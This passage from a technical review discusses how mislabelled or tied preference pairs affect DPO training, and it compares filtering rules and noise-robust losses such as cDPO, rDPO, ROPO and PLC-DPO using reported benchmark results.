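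This also explains part of the drop in GSM8K scores, since mathematics problems are common among the hard pairs. Removing half of UltraFeedback lowered the scores of all four models compared with full DPO, by about 16 points for Mistral, 6 for Llama 3, 2 for Qwen and 1 for Gemma. Some of Mistral's drop came from answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought its score back to 28.6%, close to the 30.4% it reached with full DPO. A filter that removes only the hardest pairs, where flipped labels are most likely, can therefore provide most of the benefit while keeping the correctly labelled pairs that teach harder skills, but the right cutoff depends on the model.

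### A different loss for small score gaps

Pang and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs into three groups by score gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama 3 with DPO on each sample. Both AlpacaEval win rates fell as the gaps narrowed. The model also learned faster and reached larger margins when trained on wide-gap pairs. Since the samples were the same size, the amount of data can't account for the difference.

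They suggest that DPO handles similar answers badly because lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of the chosen one. Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the wider-gap pairs, in order from widest to narrowest gap, and then applies supervised fine-tuning to the rest, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and ignores the rejected one.

By default, MixDPO uses this second loss on the 7,387 pairs with a score gap below 0.5, about 12% of the dataset. Pang and colleagues describe 0.5 as the smallest difference between scores, so these pairs appear to be exact ties. Their share matches the 12.1% of pairs with identical scores that *TODO* counted in a popular version of UltraFeedback. The remedy therefore addresses ties more than close calls. It may work because supervised fine-tuning doesn't depend on which of two equally good answers is labeled "chosen".

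On Llama 3, MixDPO raised the raw win rate from 16.8% to 36.7% and the length-controlled win rate from 9.4% to 14.4%, but it did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard, at 16.6% against 20.4%. Compared with a version that dropped the small-gap pairs, supervised fine-tuning on them improved the length-controlled win rate but not noticeably the raw one. Much of the gain in raw win rate thus came from sorting the data and keeping these pairs out of DPO.

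The remedy is sensitive to the threshold:

| Pairs moved to supervised fine-tuning | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gap below 0.5 | 36.7% | 14.4% |
| Gap below 1 | 25.5% | 6.5% |
| Gap below 1.5 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| None (ordinary DPO) | 16.8% | 9.4% |

At a threshold of 1.5, half the data goes to supervised fine-tuning, and the model's raw win rate is lower than the 10.2% it had before any preference training. A higher threshold also means more supervised fine-tuning, so these runs don't show that pairs with a gap of 1 are better suited to DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on all the chosen answers, with no DPO, produced even worse models.

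To simulate noisy scores, Pang and colleagues swapped the 10% of pairs that had the smallest gaps with the next 10%, so the smallest-gap pairs went to DPO and slightly wider ones went to supervised fine-tuning. The raw win rate fell to 30.3% and the length-controlled rate to 8.7%, below ordinary DPO. They consider the method robust because these results are comparable to those of other methods, but the swap erased the entire length-controlled gain. The noise was also mild, since no label changed and no wide-gap pair took the place of a tie. Using a reward model's scores instead of the original ratings had a similar effect, with a length-controlled rate of 7.1%.

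### Does filtering hurt truthfulness?

Pang and colleagues defend keeping hard pairs by citing *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that filtering them out harms DPO on "truthworthy" tasks, probably a misprint for "trustworthy". The cited experiment doesn't test this, because it removed pairs from a safety dataset when both answers had the same safety label, regardless of any score gap. It measured safety and helpfulness, not truthfulness. After the filtering, the model trained with DPO gave a larger share of safe answers, but it was less helpful when the removed pairs had two safe answers.

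The loss of helpfulness is still relevant because two safe answers can differ widely in helpfulness, and removing them for having equal safety labels discards that clear comparison. A filter on any single quality, such as the share of an answer's claims that are true, could also discard clear comparisons.

More direct evidence comes from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Gao, Li and colleagues found that training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, instead of all of it, lowered the score by 1 to 2 points for Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma, and raised it by 3 points for Qwen. Keeping 60% raised Mistral's score by 4 points. In the rerun by Pang and colleagues, Mistral lost 7 points and Llama 3 gained slightly. Filtering by validation loss has no consistent effect on this test, and Mistral's results alone vary by more than most of the differences between methods.

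### Training only on the smallest margins

Qi and colleagues kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins from each of four datasets. One of them, SHP, consists of human preferences, while the other three have synthetic labels. They compared the results with a random 10% and with the full data. The table gives the length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Dataset | Smallest margins, 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
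|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 / 16.7 | 16.6 / 15.5 | 17.8 / 16.5 |
| Skywork | 20.6 / 19.4 | 19.6 / 18.6 | 18.1 / 17.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 / 19.5 | 17.5 / 17.5 | 18.4 / 16.8 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 / 19.4 | 18.6 / 18.1 | 18.7 / 17.9 |

In every comparison, training on the pairs with the smallest margins gave a win rate 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than training on a random sample. With 805 test prompts, a win rate of 18% has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so the consistency across datasets is more convincing than any single result. The model's win rate was below 3% before DPO, so random pairs produced roughly nine tenths of the improvement. Training on random pairs also beat training on the full dataset in four of the eight comparisons.

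The study attributes its gains to the greater weight DPO gives pairs with small margins. But those margins come from the model used to select the pairs, and the model trained on those pairs starts with equal weight on all of them.

The smallest signed margins are also not necessarily close to zero. If the selecting model contradicts more than 10% of a dataset's labels, it contradicts the label of every pair in the selected subset. This is likely for UltraFeedback, where other reward models contradict about a quarter of the labels. If most labels in the subset were flipped, training on it should have done worse than training on random pairs. It did better, which suggests that the selecting model was often wrong and that the labels contained information the model lacked.

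Opposite ends of similar rankings can both be useful, perhaps mainly because the rankings come from models with different training. The models that compute validation loss have trained on the same dataset, so a high loss means that a label conflicts with what the models learned from the other labels. A negative margin from an outside model means that the label conflicts with that model's earlier training. The label may have been flipped, or it may reflect something new that the model could learn from the dataset.

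Choosing the pairs with the smallest margins can reduce reasoning accuracy too. Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the selected pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of labelled comparisons. On its reasoning questions, the reward model trained on all of Skywork reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 61.4% for smallest-margin pairs and 63.4% for random pairs. Smallest-margin pairs gave lower reasoning accuracy than random pairs on three of the four datasets, but higher overall accuracy on all four. Length explains only part of that overall advantage. On Skywork, training on the longest 10% of pairs gave an overall accuracy of 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for random pairs and 75.9% for smallest-margin pairs.

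Qi and colleagues report that their method also beats that of Gao, Li and colleagues, but they describe the latter as selecting pairs by policy margin and reward-model uncertainty, not by validation loss. Qi and colleagues also kept only 10% of the pairs, whereas Gao, Li and colleagues kept half and found that keeping too few hurts performance. This comparison therefore doesn't settle which end of the ranking is better.

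### Comparisons at equal dataset size

Only some of the experiments separate the choice of pairs from their number:

| Comparison | Pairs used | Equal number? |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, Li and colleagues: easiest pairs against all | 50 or 60% against 100% | No |
| Pang and colleagues: three levels of score gap | 5,000 each | Yes |
| Pang and colleagues: MixDPO against DPO | All pairs, with different losses | Yes |
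| Pang and colleagues: small gaps dropped or kept | About 88% against 100% | No |
| Qi and colleagues: smallest margins against random | 10% each | Yes |
| Qi and colleagues: smallest margins against all | 10% against 100% | No |
| Deng and colleagues: largest gaps and margins against all | 10% against 100% | No |
| Huang and colleagues: several measures against random | 40% each | Yes |

Beating the full dataset is weak evidence that a selection rule is good. Deng and colleagues kept the 10% of UltraFeedback on which outside scores and DPO margins both favored the chosen answer most strongly, and improved AlpacaEval 2 results by 3 to 8 points over the full dataset. Qi and colleagues kept the 10% with the smallest margins and also raised the raw win rate above that of the full dataset. The models and training settings differ, but a tenth of UltraFeedback seems to be enough to beat the full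 dataset even when chosen by nearly opposite rules.

The comparisons at equal size are easier to reconcile. Pang and colleagues found that wide score gaps help, perhaps because they indicate more reliable labels. Low margins also helped in Qi and colleagues' work, possibly because the model can still learn from those pairs. Huang and colleagues combined the two ideas by subtracting the absolute size of the language model's margin from the absolute score gap, so the best pairs have a wide score gap and a margin near zero. On Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the top 40% by this measure gave better results than a random 40% or the top 40% by either criterion alone.

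Using the absolute value of the margin guards against selecting pairs with flipped labels. For the mislabelled pair with a score gap of 6.2 and a margin of −5.5, subtracting the signed margin gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, which would make the pair seem extremely valuable. Subtracting the absolute margin gives 0.7, about half the average for that measure. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels more often for pairs selected with the absolute value. However, a correctly labelled pair ranks just as low if the model is confidently wrong about it, even though training on that pair could correct the mistake.

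## Loss functions built to resist flips, and how they held up

Another approach is to keep suspicious pairs and change the loss, rather than filter the pairs out. In 2023 and 2024, several research groups proposed losses meant to limit the damage from flips. Most tested these losses by flipping labels at random and training plain DPO on the same data for comparison. Developers have since switched to newer models, but the baseline runs are still useful evidence of how random flips affect plain DPO. A larger comparison from August 2026 ran new tests on several of these losses.

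### Smoothed labels and a debiased loss

Write L(m) for DPO's loss on a pair with margin m. The same pair with its label reversed has a loss of L(−m). Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023, mixes the two according to an assumed noise rate e:

cDPO loss = (1 − e) × L(m) + e × L(−m)

With smoothing, the pair's weight in the gradient becomes sigmoid(−m) − e, where m is the margin. The weight reaches zero at a margin of log((1 − e)/e), and above that training pushes the margin back down. For e = 0.2, this margin is 1.39. Smoothing therefore gives a pair with a single label a finite target margin, where DPO's is infinite.

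However, cDPO doesn't undo the flips. With a flip rate of e, the flips multiply each preference's distance from an even split by 1 − 2e, and cDPO multiplies it by 1 − 2e again. With 20% flips, a 90% preference appears as 74% in the data, and the best-fitting cDPO model lowers it to 64%.

*Provably Robust DPO* proposes a loss, rDPO, that subtracts the reversed term instead of adding it:

rDPO loss = [(1 − e) × L(m) − e × L(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

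To see why this works, take a pair whose correct label gives a margin of m. With probability 1 − e the label is intact, and the bracket is (1 − e) × L(m) − e × L(−m). With probability e the label is flipped, and the bracket is (1 − e) × L(−m) − e × L(m). Averaging the two, weighted by their probabilities, cancels the L(−m) terms and leaves L(m) multiplied by (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e. Dividing by 1 − 2e gives L(m), the loss plain DPO would have on the clean label.

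Take the pair from the first section, with a margin of 0.5 in favor of the better answer, and let e be 0.2. The last column shows the average push towards the better answer, before multiplication by beta:

| Loss | Label correct | Label flipped | Average | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| cDPO | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| rDPO | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

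On clean labels, DPO's loss would be 0.47 and its push 0.38. When some labels are flipped, rDPO still matches both values on average, while DPO gets less than half of the clean push and cDPO gets about a sixth.

When a pair's label is flipped, the correction makes rDPO push harder in the wrong direction than DPO does. Because L(−m) equals L(m) + m, the rDPO loss is the same as L(m) − m × e/(1 − 2e), which is plain DPO plus a constant push in the direction of the label. At e = 0.2, a pair's weight never falls below 0.33, however large its margin. The extra push on flipped pairs cancels out only when the model has to fit many similar pairs at once. Because the loss has no lower limit, a model that can memorize individual pairs can keep lowering it by fitting the flipped labels too.

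*Provably Robust DPO* also bounds the error of the trained model's parameters. Suppose training adjusts only d parameters on top of fixed features, as when only the last layer of a network changes, and the n training pairs vary along all of those features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then at most

C / (γ × β × (1 − 2e)) × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where β is DPO's beta, C is a constant and γ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the possible margins grow. The shortfall in average reward is proportional to this error, and also depends on how well the starting model's answers cover the features. Flips multiply the bound by 1/(1 − 2e), which is 1.7 at a noise rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. Keeping the same guarantee takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs, the same rule as before, so debiasing the loss doesn't bring back the information that flips destroy. When training changes the whole network,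 the bound gains a term that does not shrink however many pairs there are. The proof also assumes a known noise rate, which practitioners have to estimate or tune.

In the paper's own test, GPT-2 Large learned to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. The training set had 10,000 pairs, each with a clear difference in sentiment according to a classifier, and 40% of the labels were flipped. After 1,000 steps, the classifier gave the continuations an average score of 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.99 for rDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99.

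Later tests by other groups found smaller benefits. *ROPO* compares the loss functions for two models on three datasets. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO beat DPO in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 10.8 points of win rate. With the original labels, it did worse than DPO in all six, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. With 20% flipped, rDPO did better than DPO on Llama-2-7B but worse on Mistral-7B.

### Giving less weight to contradicted labels

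The next two losses need no estimate of the noise rate. They use the model's own margin as evidence about the label.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) proposes Dr. DPO, short for "distributionally robustifying DPO". It replaces the average of the pair losses with −b × log(average of e^(−loss/b)), where b is a new constant set to 1 by default. This multiplies each pair's gradient by a factor proportional to sigmoid(m)^(1/b). At b = 1, the factor is proportional to the probability the model currently assigns to the label. In the paper's toy example, with b = 0.1, a pair with a loss of 0.1 gets a factor of 2.0, and a mislabelled pair with a loss of 1.0 gets a factor of practically zero. Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs with low loss, whereas distributionally robust methods usually guard against the worst case by giving more weight to examples with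 high loss. This helps against flips, but it also reduces the influence of correctly labelled pairs that the model has not yet learned.

ROPO adds a second term to DPO's loss, alpha × sigmoid(−m), with alpha set to 14 in the main experiments. The slope of this term shrinks when the model strongly contradicts a label. With unlimited data, randomly flipping fewer than half the labels would not change where the added term alone reaches its minimum, because that depends only on which answer the majority prefers. The term therefore treats a 55% preference like a unanimous one, so ROPO keeps some of DPO's loss. Between rounds of training, ROPO also discards the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. In a test on TL;DR, about 60% of the discarded labels were deliberate flips, compared with 34% when pairs were ranked by DPO's loss. ROPO then samples new answers to the prompts from the discarded pairs,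 treats each as worse than the original answers, and keeps the new pair with the lowest loss. For Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, raising the share of flipped labels from 0 to 40% lowered the win rate by 7.9 points with DPO and 2.9 points with the new loss alone. Without the resampling, however, ROPO did slightly worse than DPO on the original labels.

The losses differ most on pairs where the model contradicts the label. The table shows each pair's weight relative to its weight at a margin of zero, with e = 0.2, b = 1 and alpha = 14:

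| Loss | Margin −3 | Margin 0 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.91 | 1 | 0.09 |
| cDPO | 2.51 | 1 | −0.51 |
| rDPO | 1.54 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |
| ROPO | 0.40 | 1 | 0.17 |

### Using clean examples or graded labels

In *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, Kong, Xu and colleagues repair the labels before training. Their method, PerpCorrect, first trains a helper model with DPO on about 50 clean pairs. It then compares the perplexity of the two answers in every noisy pair. Perplexity is high when a text is improbable under the model, so a chosen answer with a much higher perplexity than the rejected one suggests a flip. Reversing a label changes the sign of the difference in perplexity, so the method fits two mirrored bell curves to these differences, one for clean labels and one for flips. It adds the most extreme pairs to the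 helper's training set, with the apparent flips corrected, and repeats the process. Finally, it reverses the labels on the flipped side of the point where the curves cross. On Golden HH, a version of HH-RLHF with better chosen answers, Llama-2-7B reached a higher preference accuracy with the corrected labels than with plain DPO, cDPO or rDPO at flip rates from 10 to 40%. The pairs near the crossing point remain the hardest to correct because the helper model can barely separate them.

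*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces yes-or-no labels with an estimate p of the chance that the chosen answer is better. The loss multiplies DPO's margin by 2p − 1, which is 0.9 for a 95% label, 0.1 for a 55% label and 0 for a tie. It therefore ignores ties, whereas cDPO, given the same estimates, pulls their margins back to zero. The experiments used estimates from a large language model, PaLM 2-L, to train a smaller one. On Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday plans such as how to see a film, the model trained with the new loss beat PaLM 2-L's plans 85.5% of the time, compared with 83.2% for DPO and 76.0% for cDPO. On a version of the data without labels of 80% or more, cDPO fell to 68.6%, while the new loss reached 86.9%. Yet cDPO was the best on average at predicting which of two given plans the labelling model preferred, so higher preference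 accuracy again did not mean a higher win rate. The new loss helps when the labelling model is unsure, but it still gives a confident wrong label nearly full weight.

### What random flips did to plain DPO

The 2024 tests recorded the following results for DPO itself. Wu and colleagues and *ROPO* report percentages, and the IMDb figures are average sentiment scores:

| Source | Model and data | Measure | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
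|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | Preference accuracy | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B, HH-RLHF | Win rate against chosen answers | 54.4 | – | – | – | 49.0 |
| *ROPO* | Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | 90.6 | – | 86.2 | – | 82.7 |
| *ROPO* | Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | 69.8 | – | 68.3 | – | 65.8 |
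| *ROPO* | Mistral-7B, TL;DR | Win rate against chosen answers | 63.0 | – | 56.8 | – | 49.6 |
| *ROPO* | Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | 60.5 | – | 56.2 | – | 54.0 |
| *ROPO* | Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | 51.1 | – | 46.1 | – | 44.7 |
| *ROPO* | Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | Win rate against chosen answers | 56.8 | – | 42.4 | – | 35.2 |
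| *Provably Robust DPO* | GPT-2 Large, IMDb | Average sentiment score | 0.99 | – | – | – | 0.88 |

DPO got worse in every row. With 40% of the labels flipped, its win rate fell by anywhere from 4 points for Mistral-7B on Alpaca Comparison, a dialogue dataset, to nearly 22 points for Llama-2-7B on TL;DR.

Part of this range comes from the choice of opponent, because the same change in quality moves a win rate near 50% much more than a 90% win rate against an old model. On the log-odds scale, which corrects for this under the Bradley-Terry model, Mistral-7B's win rate fell by 0.70 on UltraFeedback and 0.55 on TL;DR, although the TL;DR loss is much larger in percentage points. This comparison is still rough, because *ROPO* takes the 90.6% from the published results of another model, Zephyr, not from a matching training run.

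Another reason the accuracies on HH-RLHF look stable is that they start at only 63.6% and the held-out labels also contain errors. DPO kept 83% of its advantage over the 50% expected from guessing when 20% of labels were flipped, 63% at 30% flips and 38% at 40%. Gao and colleagues found the same slow and then steep decline in their controlled study.

With Llama-2-7B, by contrast, flipping the first 20% of labels on each of the three datasets reduced performance at least twice as much as flipping the next 20%. One would expect this if the original data were barely sufficient, either because they already contained errors or because the model needs many examples of each preference. But each result seems to come from a single run, and small variations between runs could change the shape of a curve with only three points.

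Repeated passes over the data also make flips more harmful. With 20% flips on TL;DR, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 56.8% after one pass to 48.6% after three. Llama-2-7B's win rate rose from 49.0% to 53.6% with a second pass over the original labels, but with 20% flips it fell from 42.4% after one pass to 39.2% after three. Longer training gives the model more chances to fit individual flips, so two studies with the same noise rate can find different declines because they trained for different lengths of time.

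Flipped labels should do relatively little harm on the IMDb task, because the model has to learn only one distinction and the data excludes close pairs. But with 40% of labels flipped, DPO's scores still varied widely, with a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.32. A model that succeeded completely on about seven reviews in eight and failed completely on the rest would produce similar numbers.

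Wu and colleagues found on IMDb that flipped labels slowed the model's movement away from the reference model, as expected from the smaller target margins. Lowering beta lets the model move further, but with 40% of labels flipped, it did not restore the results of training on clean labels.

Dr. DPO won 56.7% of comparisons when trained on the original labels and 61.7% when trained with 40% of the labels flipped. Random flips are unlikely to have improved the answers, so differences of about 5 points in this test could be due to chance.

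### PLC-DPO and its three routes

In August 2026, Cho and colleagues published PLC-DPO, which estimates during training whether each label is clean, flipped or a tie. It first standardizes the pair's margin by subtracting a running average of recent margins and dividing by their running standard deviation. Call the result z. The three routes then receive these scores:

- clean: log(starting weight for clean) + z / 0.55
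- flip: log(starting weight for flip) − z / 0.55
- tie: log(starting weight for tie) − |z| / 1.15

A softmax exponentiates the scores for the clean, flip and tie routes and rescales them into weights that sum to one. The clean route uses DPO's loss, L(m), where m is the margin, and the flip route uses L(−m). The tie route uses whichever of those two is larger, which pulls the margin towards zero from either side. The weighted combination of the three is the corrected loss, and the final loss mixes it with ordinary DPO. Training uses ordinary DPO for the first 7% of steps, and later the corrected loss can make up as much as 85% of the mix. Its share is largest when one route clearly dominates and zero when all three have equal weight.

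The tie route has little influence under these formulas. With equal starting weights, its score can never exceed the higher of the other two. At z = 0 all three scores are equal, so the pair gets plain DPO. In a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, removing the tie route lowered the average win rate from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the flip route lowered it to 51.6%. Removing the delay, by dropping both the warm-up and the confidence rule, lowered it most, to 48.9%.

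The comparison covers five base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, each trained for one pass with a beta of 0.01. A reward model served as the judge. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO trained on the same data was 60.5%. Most of that advantage came from UltraFeedback (60.7%) and Golden HH (74.3%). On Nectar and ORPO-mix, which Cho and colleagues consider fairly clean, PLC-DPO performed about the same as DPO, with win rates of 50.6% and 50.2%.

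The choice of judge affected the size of the gains. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO scored 76.9% on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark when the reward model was the judge, and 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers. PLC-DPO still came first among the five methods that Claude compared.

### Earlier losses at 5 to 30% flips

Cho and colleagues include a baseline called "rDPO" but credit it to Park and colleagues, whose 2024 paper, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, corrects DPO's preference for long answers. Cho and colleagues' appendix on baseline settings doesn't make clear which method they ran, so the results labeled "rDPO" may not come from the debiased loss in *Provably Robust DPO*.

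The next table gives win rates on the Vicuna prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on UltraFeedback with random flips. In every column, the opponent is DPO trained on the unflipped labels. Two further baselines are γ-PO, which sets a separate target margin for each pair, and RE-PO, which estimates how likely each label is to be right and uses that estimate to mix the observed and reversed losses.

| Method | 0% flips | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
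|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rDPO" | 54.4 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| γ-PO | 52.5 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 53.1 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| RE-PO | 61.3 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

With only 80 prompts, each rate has a sampling error of about 5 points, which probably explains why ROPO and PLC-DPO seem to improve at 20% flips. The gap between these two and the other methods at 20 and 30% flips is too large to be sampling error. Dr. DPO, which had seemed almost unaffected by flips in its own paper, lost two thirds of its comparisons at 30% flips. The low beta of 0.01 may be partly responsible, because it tends to keep margins small. When all margins are near zero, Dr. DPO weights all pairs about equally, as DPO does at the start of training.

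The table has no row for plain DPO trained on the flipped labels. A second test, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained DPO on the same flipped data but used it as the opponent. The figures are averages over three benchmarks:

| Method | Nectar, 0% | ORPO-mix, 0% | Nectar, 20% | ORPO-mix, 20% | Nectar, 30% | ORPO-mix, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rDPO" | 48.3 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 48.1 | 41.5 |
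| γ-PO | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 48.6 | 50.3 | 51.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 46.2 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 50.6 | 54.3 | 51.9 |
| RE-PO | 46.0 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 55.1 | 49.8 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 50.3 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 69.3 | 68.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 50.9 | 56.5 | 60.5 | 72.3 | 69.5 |

These win rates don't show how much worse DPO's answers became. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO could have risen from 50.0% to 72.3% even if its own answers stayed the same or got worse, as long as DPO's declined more.

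PLC-DPO and DPO were equal on the original Nectar labels. If flips did not improve PLC-DPO, and if win rates combine across comparisons as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, DPO trained with 30% flips would lose to DPO trained without them at least 72% of the time. Dr. DPO stayed close to DPO in this second test, so its score of 33.8% against clean DPO in the first may be near what DPO would have scored with flips. Both inferences are rough, but they suggest that 30% random flips did substantial harm, more than one would expect from the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve.

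Resisting noise can make results worse. When trained on the original Nectar labels, ROPO lost to plain DPO in about three quarters of the comparisons, and on prompts from HH-RLHF it won only 12.7%. The size of the loss depended on the base model. Averaged over the benchmarks that Cho and colleagues ran for each model, ROPO's win rate after training on Nectar was 26% for Qwen2.5, 36% for Mistral and 48% for Llama 3. ROPO always discards a fixed share of pairs and gives less weight to labels that conflict with the model's own ranking. If nearly all labels are correct, the pairs it suppresses are mostly ones the model could have learned from.

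### Which flips PLC-DPO detects

Cho and colleagues measured how well flipped pairs were detected by the chance that a randomly picked flipped pair gets a higher flip weight than a randomly picked unaltered one. Guessing would score 50%. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the score was 73%. The average flip weight was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on unaltered pairs. Because unaltered pairs were four times as common, they still received over 60% of the total flip weight, although some of their labels were probably wrong to begin with.

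Detection failed when the flips fell on pairs that Cho and colleagues call hard:

| Flips on hard pairs | Average flip weight, flipped pairs | Average flip weight, other pairs | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.28 | 29% |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.35 | 37% |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 49% |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.43 | 59% |

At noise rates of 5 and 10%, PLC-DPO was more likely to reverse an unaltered label than a flipped one. Cho and colleagues emphasize that the total flip weight rises with the noise rate, and they warn against treating the detection score as accuracy because the unaltered pairs include natural errors. But those errors alone would hardly push the score so far below 50%. If the model's preferences tended to differ from the original labels on the hard pairs, flipping those labels would make them match the model's preferences, and a method that relies on the model's margin would then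 treat the flipped labels as correct.

### Replacing up to 30% of pairs with ties

In a separate test, Cho and colleagues replaced between 5 and 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose answers had equal scores, and chose the labels on these ties at random. The dataset kept its size, so any effect combines the added ties with the loss of informative pairs. They retrained each method and averaged its win rate over three benchmarks, again with DPO trained on the same data as the opponent:

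| Share of ties | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.8 | 58.3 |
| 5% | 45.1 | 60.7 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 59.7 |
| 20% | 51.3 | 64.4 |
| 30% | 51.6 | 68.5 |

PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. RE-PO, which can only accept or reverse a label, ended up performing about as well as DPO.

The tie route itself probably contributed little. When Cho and colleagues applied a PLC-DPO model trained on the original data to the set with 30% ties, the average tie weight was 0.094 on the added ties and 0.084 on the other pairs. The flip weight differed more, at 0.19 on the added ties and 0.13 on the other pairs. Raising the flip weight on a tie reduces the effect of its arbitrary label, because the clean and flip routes train the model in opposite directions. On MultiPref, the average tie weight rose only from 0.081 for unanimous pairs to 0.100 for pairs that most annotators had called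 ties. PLC-DPO therefore seems to limit the damage from ties mostly by giving them a higher flip weight, without reliably identifying which pairs are ties.

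## Flips on clear pairs, on close pairs and by answer length

Most tests of noise-resistant losses flip labels at random, so clear and close pairs are equally likely to be mislabeled. Gao and colleagues compared random flips with flips concentrated on close pairs and found no significant difference in harm, but their noise sources differed little at the rates where quality fell steeply. DPO's loss gives reasons to expect a difference, but the largest one measured so far came from flips that depend on answer length.

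### How hard a wrong label pulls

A pair's weight in DPO's gradient is the model's current probability that the label is reversed. If training has brought the margins in line with the true reward gaps, the weights are as follows:

| Reward gap | Weight, correct label | Weight, flipped label | Correct labels that balance one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
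| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |

At a margin of 3, one flipped label contributes as much to the gradient as 20 correct labels on similar pairs. The margin can stay at 3 only if at most one label in 21 is wrong, which is the error rate the Bradley-Terry model predicts at that margin. At a margin of 0.1, a flipped label contributes only about 10% more than a correct one.

The model also learns a smaller mistake from a flipped label on a close pair. If it wrongly prefers the worse of two answers, it loses 0.1 in reward when the gap between them is 0.1, and 3 when the gap is 3. Each flipped label on a clear pair should therefore do more harm to plain DPO than one on a close pair.

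The difference in weight between flipped and correct labels takes time to appear, because every pair starts with a weight of one half. The difference also depends on beta. To reach a margin of 3, training must shift the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities by 30 at a beta of 0.1 and by 300 at a beta of 0.01. With a very low beta, most margins may stay small enough that flipped and correct labels have about equal weight throughout training.

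However, flips on clear pairs are easier to find than flips on close pairs, because they contradict what the model learns from other pairs. Plain DPO does not detect them, so this helps only developers who filter the data, correct the labels or use a loss that reacts to such contradictions.

### What a single label can reveal

Even someone who knows the true reward gap cannot always tell whether a fault has reversed a label. Luo and colleagues derived the lowest possible error rate, which is 45% at a gap of 0.2 and 5% at a gap of 3. They assumed that faults reverse half of all labels, in which case the best strategy is to call a label reversed whenever it favors the worse answer.

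Real faults should be rarer than that. If they reverse 20% of labels, then by Bayes' rule a label favoring the worse answer has an 83% chance of being a reversal at a gap of 3. At a gap of 0.2 the chance is 23%, barely above the 20% base rate, so "correcting" all such labels would spoil about three intact ones for every reversal it repaired. A reversal is the more likely explanation only when the gap exceeds log((1 − e)/e), where e is the share of reversed labels. This threshold is 1.39 at 20% reversals and 2.20 at 10%, so rarer reversals are harder to identify.

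This is the basis for the finding that "flips on close calls cannot be undone by any method". On a close pair, a label reversed by a fault looks just like an ordinary disagreement between raters, so no method can tell which labels the fault reversed. A model can still learn which answer is better if it sees enough similar pairs and fewer than half their labels are reversed.

Flips on close pairs distort the estimate of how large the quality gaps between answers are. Clear pairs show which qualities raters care about, and in what proportion, but raters agree on them almost regardless of the size of the gap. So the size has to be estimated from how often raters disagree on close pairs. Flips on those pairs add to the apparent disagreement, so every method will underestimate the gaps. In DPO, this acts roughly like a larger beta and keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

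### Reliability weights in simulations

Luo and colleagues built a method around this analysis, reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO). It gives each pair a weight w between 0 and 1. Where DPO uses the model's implied probability p for the label, RW-DPO uses

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

A weight of 1 leaves the pair as it is in DPO, a weight of 1/2 removes its influence, and a weight of 0 reverses the label.

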